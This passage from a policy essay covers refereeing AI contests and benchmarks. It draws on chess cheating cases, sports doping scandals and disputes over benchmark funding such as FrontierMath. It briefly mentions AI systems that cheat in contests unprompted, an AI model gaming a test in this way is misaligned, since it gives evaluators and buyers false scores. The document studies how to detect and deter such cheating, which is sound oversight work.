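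The agency has to prove the violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the people judging the case. FIDE's ethics commission (2014) placed this standard between a balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt, and said that cheating cases should require at least that. It also rejected a proposal to allow statistics as the only evidence. FIDE has since changed its position, and a high enough z-score now creates a presumption of guilt.

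The organiser can make violations easier to prove by forbidding the means of cheating as well as cheating itself, as FIDE does with phones. Its disciplinary commission banned Kirill Shevchenko without establishing that he had used the phone he hid, according to ChessBase's *Ethics Commission sanctions Kirill Shevchenko with a ban of three years* (2025). An AI contest could treat an undeclared network connection or a deleted log as a violation, whether or not the entrant gained from it.

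In 2003, the ICGA expelled a program called List because its author refused to let anyone inspect the code. It was more lenient in 2006 with Lion++, a program based on Fruit. The ICGA disqualified Lion++ after two experts independently concluded that it was not original. But it let the entrants return later with another program, because they had credited Letouzey, Fruit's author, in the program's comments and had misread the instruction to name him on the entry form.

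A fair rule for AI entrants would ask for more proof as the consequences get worse:

| Consequence | What the organiser has to show |
|---|---|
| Calling a score provisional | An unexplained anomaly or a missing record |
| Voiding the score and keeping the prize | That the entry probably broke a rule, whether or not anyone meant it to |
| Banning the company or accusing it of cheating | To comfortable satisfaction, that people at the company knew about the violation or hid it |

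The second row extends strict liability from systems that cheat unprompted, discussed earlier, to every kind of violation. Strict liability would be unfair in the third row. For example, if a rival posted sealed problems where the entrant was likely to collect them, the score would be worthless but the entrant would have done nothing wrong.

### What belongs in the entry contract

An organiser can't search a company's offices or demand its files. Apart from going to court, it has only the powers that entrants accept when they sign up. The contract should therefore list the violations, the maximum penalty for each and the period in which the organiser can reopen a result. The ICGA lost the argument over its lifetime ban largely because it hadn't written such a list before the contests.

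Withholding the prize is a simple penalty to enforce, but it is too small on its own. If cheats who are caught lose only a $1 million prize, and a win is worth $50 million, the organiser would have to catch 98% of them to make cheating unprofitable. Entrants could also pay a deposit, but a deposit large enough to deter a big company would keep out small companies.

**Provisional results** do more, because they affect the advertising. The organiser can call every score provisional until the audits are finished, and the contract can require companies to do the same. A few weeks would be enough to check logs and repeat some runs. But a Kaggle team that hid stolen answers in its code went unnoticed for nine months, so the organiser should hold the prize money for longer.

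Retained records would have made the Rybka inquiry far easier. The ICGA now requires entrants to keep their source code for at least a year after a championship, and the tournament director can demand the code and a working copy before and during the event. The director may pass them to experts but must take reasonable steps to keep them confidential. A year is too short, because the complaint about Rybka came in 2011 and the rule would have preserved at most the last of the five disputed entries. Entrants in an AI contest should keep the model, its settings and the logs for as long as the organiser can reopen the result.

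The organiser needs its own records. Cruz and Aji propose a public manifest for every run, listing the entry's version, its settings and limits, the number of failures, and the reason for any exclusion. Companies that keep their models private could publish totals instead of full logs.

**Audit rights** let the organiser check those records. The contract should say who may inspect the model and logs, where, and how they will protect trade secrets. The inspectors shouldn't work for a rival, although rivals can suggest what to look for. If a company refuses access or has lost the records, the organiser should be able to void the score without proving anything else.

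**Public retraction** matters because a false result keeps attracting customers until somebody corrects it. The contract can require a company to correct its announcement within a few days of a final decision, in the same places and as prominently as the original.

**Bans** need a fixed length and a clear scope. A 12-month ban, like Baidu's from ImageNet, would be long for a company that releases several models a year, but it would have little effect if a subsidiary could enter the same model. Asking other organisers to adopt the ban, as the ICGA's charter allowed, makes it stronger but risks a lawsuit like that of Hans Niemann, who accused Chess.com and others of an unlawful boycott. Each organiser should therefore examine the evidence and decide for itself.

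### Appeals

Cruz and Aji expect most disputes to come from scoring bugs and harness failures rather than cheating, and suggest a light appeals process for these disputes. Someone other than the person who ran the test could decide such an appeal in a few days.

An accusation of cheating needs a slower process and a different set of judges. FIDE's ethics commission recommended separating investigators from judges, and two of its members stepped aside from a case about FIDE's elections because of their roles in those elections. The commission also warned against hurrying, noting that national chess federations had judged some cases quickly and ordinary courts had soon annulled the decisions. Another FIDE committee had proposed that an accused player should win automatically if there was no judgment by the 76th day. The ethics commission opposed this because a good lawyer could raise enough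 objections to delay the judgment past the deadline.

Shevchenko's case shows that a proper appeal needn't take years. The first decision came in March 2025. FIDE's appeal decision (2025) records that both he and FIDE's own fair play commission appealed, so the appeal chamber could raise the penalty as well as lower it. By 1 September the chamber had unanimously confirmed his guilt and increased the penalty, according to ChessBase's *FIDE announces final decision on Shevchenko's case* (2025). The original ban ran from October 2024, when he last competed, so waiting for a decision didn't lengthen his time out of competition. The organiser of an AI competition could work to a similar timetable and leave the score provisional until the appeal ends.

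### Whistleblowers and the law

Only an insider is likely to reveal some kinds of cheating, such as a hint typed into a private system. But an engineer who saw it may have signed a confidentiality agreement and may fear losing their job.

The entry contract can state that no confidentiality agreement prevents staff from reporting a violation to the organiser, and that retaliation is also a violation. Reports should go to someone independent of both the organiser and the entrants. The organiser could also pay a reward from the prize money it withholds. Staff who report a suspicion privately and in good faith should be protected even if they turn out to be wrong. FIDE made a similar distinction when it banned Vladimir Kramnik over the way he had made his allegations in public.

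US securities law offers much larger rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. But it enforces rules on investments, so an engineer who reports a rigged contest would qualify only if the company had used the result to mislead investors.

Advertising law covers false claims to customers. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. The commission's order required the company to have evidence for such claims, keep that evidence and notify customers. A company that advertised a contest score it knew to be false would risk similar action. A true score quoted without its conditions would be harder to challenge.

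Investors can lose much more than customers. Also in 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud, alleging that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand. Passing off human work as a machine's is also one of the main ways to cheat in an AI contest, and a start-up could use a medal to raise as much money from investors.

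Fraud cases are slow, and prosecutors have to prove that someone knowingly deceived investors. An organiser can make this easier to prove by requiring a named executive to sign a statement before the results come out, listing the model, the tools and any human involvement. If the statement is false and the company then raises money on the result, investors and prosecutors will know who signed it and when.

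## Who pays for and controls the referee

Checks and penalties only work if the organiser is willing to use them against an entrant it may depend on. A referee is captured when the people it is supposed to police control it or have undue influence over it. Influence can come through several routes:

- Funding: an entrant, or an investor in one, pays a large share of the organiser's costs.
- Board seats: entrants' representatives help choose the rules, the officials or the cases to pursue.
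- Participation: few people follow a contest without the famous companies, so the organiser is afraid of losing them.
- Shared staff: the people who write problems or judge answers used to work for an entrant, or hope to.
- Fear of scandal: exposing a cheat also exposes the organiser's failure to stop it, so silence is tempting.

A referee has a conflict of interest if it has a reason to favour someone, and is biased if it actually does. Outsiders can often find a conflict by reading accounts and lists of board members, but to prove bias they have to show that the referee treated one party differently from others in the same position. That usually takes internal documents or a witness, and cases in sport suggest that it also takes years.

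### Russia's state scheme

In December 2014 the German broadcaster ARD alleged that Russian athletes, coaches, doctors and testers were working together to supply drugs and hide the evidence. In 2016 the former director of the Moscow laboratory described the scheme to American journalists, and WADA asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate.

McLaren found that the sports ministry controlled the results. When a sample in Moscow looked positive, the laboratory told the ministry, which decided whether to protect the athlete. If it did, the laboratory reported a negative. False reporting was harder at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where foreign experts were present, so the security service opened the sealed bottles and the laboratory replaced the urine with clean samples. McLaren's second report, in December 2016, traced manipulation back to the 2012 London Olympics.

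In Russia, sealed bottles, code numbers and an accredited laboratory didn't protect doping tests, because the state controlled the people who handled the samples. *Independence of the Doping Control Process* (2026), a history by iNADO, the association of national anti-doping agencies, notes that an outside team from the Council of Europe inspected the programme in 2013 and reported no problems of this kind.

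WADA recommended banning the whole Russian team from the 2016 Rio Olympics, but the International Olympic Committee (IOC) refused and left the decision to each sport's federation. Transparency International's *Cleaning up sport* (2016) notes that WADA's then president, Craig Reedie, had been an IOC member since 1994. Despite this clear conflict of interest, WADA made a recommendation the IOC disliked.

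Investigators proved corruption in other cases. A French court convicted the former president of world athletics in 2020 over payments to cover up Russian doping cases. According to iNADO, McLaren found 40 hidden positive drug tests in weightlifting and more than $10 million unaccounted for. A Norwegian court convicted the former president of the biathlon federation, who had sat on WADA's board while protecting Russian interests.

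### Cycling and Lance Armstrong

The cycling federation, the UCI, took money from Lance Armstrong, a rider it was testing. Cyclingnews' *McQuaid reveals Armstrong made two donations to the UCI* (2010) reports that Armstrong gave $25,000 in 2002 and that his management company gave $100,000 in 2005. The federation's president, Pat McQuaid, denied any favouritism but had earlier conceded that accepting Armstrong's money may have been a mistake.

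The UCI later commissioned an inquiry by Haas, Marty and Nicholson (2015), *Cycling Independent Reform Commission*. They investigated a rumour that the first donation had paid for hiding a positive test from 2001 and found no evidence of a link, according to Courthouse News. But they did find that the UCI had done Armstrong favours, including accepting a backdated prescription in 1999 after he tested positive for corticosteroids. Sports Integrity Initiative describes this as part of a policy of using him to grow the sport.

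The UCI also influenced an investigation that was supposed to be independent. In 2005 it hired a Dutch lawyer, Emile Vrijman, after a newspaper reported that Armstrong's old samples contained EPO. Stickybottle's *UCI relaxing doping rules for Armstrong comeback* quotes the commission's finding that the UCI restricted Vrijman to procedural questions, against his own suggestion, and told the public otherwise. The UCI and Armstrong's team then helped write the report, and neither acknowledged it.

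The donations alone prove only a conflict of interest. The prescription and the edited report are evidence of bias, because they show the federation bending its procedures for one rider. The federation's dependence on a star probably influenced it more than the $125,000 in donations did. An AI contest could depend on a famous company in the same way without taking any money from it.

### How governments and the Olympic movement share WADA

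After the drug seizures at the 1998 Tour de France, the International Olympic Committee and governments set up the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) and divided control between them. Its highest body is a 42-member Foundation Board, which delegates management to a 16-member Executive Committee, according to WADA (2025). Sport and governments have equal numbers of seats, and a few more go to athletes and national agencies. The Olympic movement also matches what governments pay to fund WADA.

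Dividing control of WADA between governments and the Olympic movement makes it harder for either side to capture the agency alone, but both have athletes or events to protect. The matching rule also increases a government's leverage when it refuses to pay. The US share for 2026 was $3.96 million, about 7.6% of WADA's budget. If the US withholds its share and the Olympic movement withholds the same amount, WADA loses about 15% of its budget.

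The US began withholding its WADA dues because of a case involving 23 Chinese swimmers. Of the 60 samples they gave in early January 2021, 28 tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping agency concluded that the swimmers had eaten food contaminated in a hotel kitchen, and it did not suspend or name them. WADA reviewed the file, decided not to appeal and said nothing in public. The New York Times and ARD revealed the case in April 2024.

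WADA argued that it had no evidence to disprove the explanation and would have lost an appeal. It hired a Swiss prosecutor, Eric Cottier, and asked him whether there was any sign of bias towards China or other impropriety, and whether it was reasonable not to appeal (WADA, *Case of the 23 swimmers who tested positive for trimetazidine*, 2024). Cottier found no bias and considered the decision reasonable, but said that China's agency had broken some of the rules (*Investigation report in relation to 28 positive tests for Trimetazidine*, 2024).

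Cottier's full report was more critical of WADA than those answers were. ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'* quotes him as calling WADA's silence "curious" and its lack of reaction "surprising". WADA's chief scientist had doubted that a few micrograms of the drug in a kitchen could have contaminated so many people, but he couldn't rule it out. Cottier attributed WADA's conduct to expediency more than favouritism. Travis Tygart, head of the US anti-doping agency USADA, complained in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA's Full Cottier Report* that WADA had restricted the inquiry to "two surface questions".

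Tygart has a point about the questions, because an organisation under suspicion shouldn't choose its investigator and write the brief. But Cottier published criticism of his client, and nobody has shown that WADA edited his conclusions the way the UCI edited Vrijman's. The public evidence shows poor handling and a conflict of interest, but it doesn't establish that WADA favoured China.

The US has now withheld three years of WADA dues, under presidents of both parties. It owes $11.4 million, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). A law of 3 February 2026 blocks payment until outside anti-doping experts and auditors have examined whether WADA's governing bodies are doing their duty (Fox Mandal's *US law makes WADA funding contingent on independent audit*). WADA rejected the audit, saying it already undergoes enough of them (AP's *At Olympics, anti-doping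 watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*). The yearly audit of its accounts can't settle the argument because it checks where the money went, not how officials decided a case.

WADA's president said in February that the agency was "financially very stable". By November its own risk committee considered finances the agency's biggest risk, according to *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026). WADA had already cut research funding and left jobs vacant.

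The US has also lost influence by withholding the money, because countries that don't pay can't sit on WADA's top bodies. In September the Executive Committee voted unanimously to stop a host country's agency from planning tests or choosing whom to test at its own Olympics, starting in January 2027. The US objected, as *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (Xiang, 2026) reports, but it had no seat and so couldn't vote against the rule. The rule is sensible after Sochi, but the next Summer Games are in Los Angeles, so it also limits USADA, one of WADA's fiercest critics.

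The US may be demanding accountability, using money to pressure a referee that judges American athletes, or both, and it is hard to tell which. A funder with a legitimate complaint and one who wants favours can make the same threat, so the organiser needs a way to hear complaints that doesn't depend on who pays.

### Who funds AI contests and benchmarks

The best-known dispute of this kind in AI concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. At about the same time, Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper. In January a contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about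 the funding.

OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and admitted that Epoch AI should have insisted on more transparency. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept that promise, and even if it did, it could have used the problems to choose between versions of a model.

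Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, but that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to 50 of them. Epoch AI did the same for a later, harder set. Withholding solutions lets Epoch AI compare scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has seen with scores on the rest, but 50 problems are too few to detect a small advantage. For a model that scores about 25%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the 50 problems with withheld solutions and the other 250.

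In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of OpenAI's o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had used a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed, so the lower result doesn't show that the December score was false. Epoch AI published a score less than half its funder's, which is some evidence against bias. The late disclosure of the funding still did damage, because readers in December had no reason to discount the score.

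Chatbot Arena began as a university project. In May 2025 its operator, by then a company, raised $100 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, whose models Arena ranks. Arena also sells evaluations to model developers, including some on its leaderboard. Nobody has shown that Arena changed a ranking for an investor or customer, but large developers value the private testing described earlier and use it most.

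An old gift is a weaker reason for concern. In 2011 Google gave the International Mathematical Olympiad €1 million to help pay for the next five contests, the last of which took place ten years before the IMO's president confirmed Google DeepMind's gold-medal score. That gift is little reason to doubt the marks. An organiser hoping for another donation might still want to please Google, so the IMO should publish any current or promised funding.

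The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) received money from AI companies in the same year it let them compete. According to the committee's minutes, the idea of including them came up during sponsorship talks, and several committee members learned of it only after the companies had been invited. The treasurer called the amounts "substantial" but said they were part of private agreements. The IOI budgeted a total income of only €27,500 for the following year, so even a payment that is modest for an AI company could matter a great deal. The president said the 2025 event might not have happened without global sponsors.

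The AI track of the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) published its terms, which makes them easier to judge. Sponsors get two free entries, everyone else gets one, and each extra model costs €25,000. Entering a second model gives a company another chance at a lucky result. Any company can buy that chance, but sponsors get it without paying the extra fee.

The jury terms are more troubling. Each entrant may nominate one juror, whom the existing jury and the board must approve. Jurors can ask questions, hear results and propose decisions, but only the scientific committee and the board can make binding decisions about an organisation. An entrant's nominee might therefore help judge a rival and, because the jury reads the companies' confidential logs, see how the rival's system works. IOAI could keep the nominees as technical advisers but exclude them from verification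 and from any discussion of their own company or its competitors.

A referee's staff can have conflicts of interest even when its funding creates none. In April 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI models and needs AI developers as customers. Changing jobs is not improper, and people who understand these tests are scarce, but judges who expect to sell to an entrant later have a reason to be lenient. Their contracts should therefore include a cooling-off period.

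### Making a referee harder to capture

Funding is safest when the organiser gets it before the contest and can't lose it by publishing an unwelcome result. If ten entrants each pay €50,000 into a common fund and one leaves, the organiser loses 10% of its income, whereas losing a sponsor that pays 60% could end the contest. Multi-year payments into an account that the entrants can't freeze would further reduce the risk of losing funding.

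Pooling entrants' money doesn't help when they all want the same thing, such as easier problems or less disclosure. A funder with no model to sell is better. For example, the trading firm XTX Markets funds the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, and British taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute. METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it relies on them for access to models. Public money has risks too, as the US dispute with WADA shows. Governments may want their own country's companies to win.

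Wohnig and colleagues would charge entrants only for computing. They argue for independent oversight and mention credit-rating agencies such as Moody's as a credible example from finance. These agencies are an odd model, because companies that issue bonds pay for their own ratings. In 2017 Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million to settle US claims that it had inflated ratings before the financial crisis.

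**Dividing the work** limits what any funder or board member can influence. FrontierMath's funder, for example, should not have held the solutions. WADA's new rule for Olympic hosts divides the work. An earlier proposal, reported in Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026), would still let host agencies help with logistics, education and contact with the police. An AI sponsor could likewise pay for the venue or the computers without access to the problems, the logs or the judges.

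**The International Testing Agency (ITA)** began work in 2018, after the Russian doping scandal, to run tests for sports federations that would otherwise police their own stars. The IOC set up a $30 million fund to create it. By 2024 the Olympic movement supplied only 9% of the ITA's budget, according to ADAS, Serbia's anti-doping agency, and most of the rest came from more than 70 sports bodies that use its services.

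Critics doubted the independence of the International Testing Agency (ITA) from the start. The sports movement proposed all five original board members, though a committee appointed by WADA vetted them (Sports Integrity Initiative). A group of swimming coaches wrote that the ITA was "neither independent, nor is it an authority" in a letter quoted by Play the Game's *Independent Testing Authority is 'fixing failed system with broken'*. The board now has seven members, four of whom count as independent. The ITA's *Minutes ITA Foundation Board 2025.12.02* (2026) show that the IOC and federations still help choose the candidates before WADA's panel examines them.

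The ITA's main weakness may be that federations can choose whether to hire it. The minutes list football, tennis, rugby, skiing and ice hockey among the sports whose federations have not joined. A federation that dislikes the results could also hire someone else. The agency also depends on local organisers. Two months before the 2026 Winter Olympics in Italy, the laboratory wasn't fully operational and key jobs were unfilled.

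Organisers of AI competitions could share an agency to hold sealed problems, watch runs and keep logs. A small olympiad would then not need its own specialists, and a company couldn't pressure the agency by abandoning one contest. The organisers should hire the agency on fixed-term contracts and publish the reason if any organiser leaves early.

**Publishing conflicts of interest** lets readers decide how much to trust a result. WADA's 2026 guidelines require its board and committee members to sign a yearly statement that they have no conflict. A list of their actual interests would be more useful. For an AI contest, the list should give the amount each entrant or its investors paid, what the payer received, and the judges' shareholdings and recent employers. It should appear before the contest, since FrontierMath's readers learned of the funding only after the score had made news. Disclosure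 doesn't remove a conflict, and a long list can make a bad arrangement look respectable.

**Outside appeal** can correct a referee that is too lenient as well as one that is too harsh. The American sprinter Erriyon Knighton tested positive for a steroid in March 2024. A US tribunal accepted that contaminated oxtail was to blame and imposed no ban. USADA chose not to appeal, but WADA and World Athletics did, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport banned him for four years. *US sprinter Knighton loses appeal, four-year ban upheld* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Switzerland's highest court rejected his appeal in December 2026.

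The case is very similar to that of the Chinese swimmers. Each country's agency accepted an explanation that cleared its own athletes, but only the American decision faced an appeal. The evidence differed, so the two decisions didn't necessarily deserve the same result, but the contrast shows why someone other than the organiser and the accused should be able to appeal. In an AI contest, a rival entrant or an independent auditor could have that right when the organiser clears a suspicious result.

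**Rotation** stops long relationships from turning into loyalty. The biathlon president convicted in Norway had held his post for 25 years. The ITA limits its board members to eight years in total, while Sport Resolutions' *WADA Foundation Board approves changes to Statutes and Governance Regulations* reports that WADA's president can serve nine. Nine years is a very long time in AI, so a contest could replace a third of its judges every year. This would keep some experience on the panel while preventing any entrant from facing the same judges for long.

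### If companies refuse to enter

A strict referee may drive away the entrants it needs. The World Anti-Doping Agency can require athletes to accept its rules because there is only one Olympics, but an AI company can decline a contest, test its own model and announce the score. OpenAI turned down the version of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad it was offered and still got worldwide attention for its result. The organiser therefore has a reason to relax its rules for the most famous companies.

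Staying away can also hurt a company. Suppose five companies would score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 in a strict contest, and buyers know these scores but not which company would get which. If nobody enters, buyers expect 70 from each. The two strongest companies gain by entering, which lowers what buyers expect from the other three to 60. The company that would score 70 then gains by entering, followed by the one that would score 60. Only the weakest company is left, so buyers can infer that it would score 50. Economists call this process unravelling.

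Companies can decline to enter without looking weak if buyers believe the companies' own scores, or if even a strong company would have a good reason to decline, such as protecting its model weights. An organiser can make declining harder to excuse by keeping fees low, offering a secure way to run private models and publishing the names of companies that decline. It can also test publicly available models without asking. Governments and large customers could help by accepting only independently supervised scores when they buy AI systems.

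Some evidence suggests that firm rules don't always drive companies away. Chip makers let rivals examine their MLPerf results because customers value those results. ARC Prize turned away Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over its data terms but published a score for the company's Opus 5 a month later. However, these organisers already had reputations, and a new contest would have less power to refuse.

A new organiser may have to start with smaller companies and open models and wait for the largest companies to join, but that is better than weakening the checks to attract them. In the 1980s the Australian Institute of Sport both trained elite athletes and tested them for drugs. iNADO quotes a parliamentary inquiry that found the institute's testing policy "worse than no drug program at all", because athletes who doped could point to the tests as proof that they were clean.
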